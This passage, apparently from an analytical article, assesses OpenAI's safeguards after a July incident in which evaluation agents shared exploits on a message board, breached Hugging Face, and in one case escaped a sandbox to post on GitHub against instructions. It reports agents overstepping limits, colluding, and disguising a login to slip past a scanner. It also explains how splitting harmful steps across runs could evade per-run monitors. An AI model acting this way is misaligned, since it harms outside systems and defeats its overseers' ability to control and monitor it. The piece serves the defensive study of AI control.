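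The strongest evidence that the monitor works comes from replaying the July incident, when no monitor was running on the evaluations involved. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor in its investigation better at finding this kind of behavior, and it doesn't say whether it had improved the deployed system in the same way. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's developers hadn't studied while building it.

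OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with this result, so it is hard to know how useful the warning would have been. If the monitor wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand, a batch of 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms, and staff would have half an hour to dismiss each one or stop work.

A day's warning would probably have been enough to prevent the break-in, but it might not have kept the agents from sharing what they knew. Even if OpenAI met both 30-minute targets, an hour could pass between the first suspicious message and a pause. Within that first hour on the main July board, an agent had proposed the shortcut for working out the flags.

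Monitors also have to assess an agent's actions together. OpenAI found that a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to something it would never approve, so it built a monitor that reads an agent's whole run and can pause it. The company tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. It caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the missed ones minor. But a model doesn't always misbehave the same way twice, so a replay may not reproduce the original problem.

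Samples that communicate can split a harmful sequence of actions across several runs. One might find a login, a second might check that it works, and a third might use it. Each step could look fairly innocent to a monitor that reads each run separately. OpenAI doesn't say whether its investigators compare runs, but the collaboration in July suggests that they should.

### Changing the instructions and tools

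The July agents worked without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. These include a *system prompt* (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) and a *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it uses them). After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks.

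OpenAI's August post says this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the ChatGPT harness and system prompt. OpenAI's technical report gives the same figure for ChatGPT in one place. Elsewhere it says that preliminary experiments with the harness and prompt for Codex, the company's coding product, cut the tendency to less than 1% of its original level, which is also a drop of more than 100x. The report may be describing two experiments, or one experiment with the product misnamed.

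OpenAI doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs. Suppose 10% of agents tried to compromise infrastructure under the research setup, and the production setup cut that to 0.1%. Among 20,000 agents, the number trying would fall from 2,000 to 20. That would be a large improvement if the agents couldn't communicate, but with a shared board, any one of the 20 could post what it found for the other 19,980.

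Telling a model to stay within its assigned systems takes less work than monitoring it, but OpenAI didn't do this in July. The company was trying to measure the most its models could do, and its filters for dangerous requests would have blocked the test. An instruction, unlike those filters, could leave a model's hacking skill intact while making clear which targets are off limits. The published results don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the harness, so outsiders can't tell how much a few added sentences would have achieved.

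OpenAI also offers a feature called *auto-review*, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. A training run has thousands of samples and no user waiting to answer, so the reviewer would have to block the action or stop the sample.

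### Training models to refuse and to stop

OpenAI is also building training environments to change what its models do when they find a channel. The environments are meant to teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions and stick to their original task, even when they come across exposed passwords or persuasive peers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the aim is to make agents resistant to manipulation over channels they can't verify. The company hasn't published results from this training.

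In July, a few agents read the board and walked away from the attack without any such training, which gives some reason for hope. The new environments should help with cases like the agent that gave in after a six-minute deadline. But to learn from these environments, a model needs a way to tell authorized instructions from other text. A collaboration tool can mark its messages as genuine, which is another advantage of an approved channel.

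A model can also distrust instructions without distrusting information. For example, it can ignore every command on a board and still use the passwords posted there. Most of the July agents that joined the attack seem to have done so because the discovery looked useful, not because another agent told them to. Training against bad instructions alone might therefore have changed less than one would expect from the more dramatic messages.

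Teaching models to stop when a task is broken addresses the cause more directly, since no model had ever solved nearly all of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. But even when OpenAI's graders reward stopping safely, an agent can't always tell an impossible task from a very hard one. OpenAI also regards persistence as crucial for complex work. A model that gives up too readily would be safer but less useful, and its scores would understate its abilities.

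OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. This could matter a good deal for an agent that is told on its first day to work alone and finds a message board on its third.

### What each safeguard leaves open

Limiting communication between samples would not have prevented one of the incidents that led OpenAI to rebuild its safeguards for long-running models, because the agent involved did not contact any other. It was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The benchmark's own instructions called for a public post on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The agent spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub.

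The post did spread a discovery. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen it. One later submission, from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, built on the idea and credited the post.

| Safeguard | What it can catch that a communication limit misses | What it can miss that a communication limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | An agent breaking out alone, or misusing an approved tool | Friendly help that spoils a test score, and secrets that spread before staff respond |
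| Production harness and prompt | An agent that treats outside systems as fair targets | One rare offender supplying thousands of others |
| Training to distrust instructions | Bad orders that arrive through an approved tool or a web page | Passwords and answers, which aren't orders |
| Training to stop on broken tasks | Lone agents looking for workarounds | Agents with sound tasks copying each other's answers |
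| Reviewers built on a different model | Copies that make the same choice without a message | Samples that pool their work before review |

Limiting communication can also protect the other safeguards. The agent that disguised its login had found a blind spot in a scanner. Working alone, it could exploit the blind spot only until its run ended, unless training rewarded the trick and later versions of the model kept the habit. On a shared board, every other agent could have learned the trick within minutes, and the scanner would have become useless against all of them.
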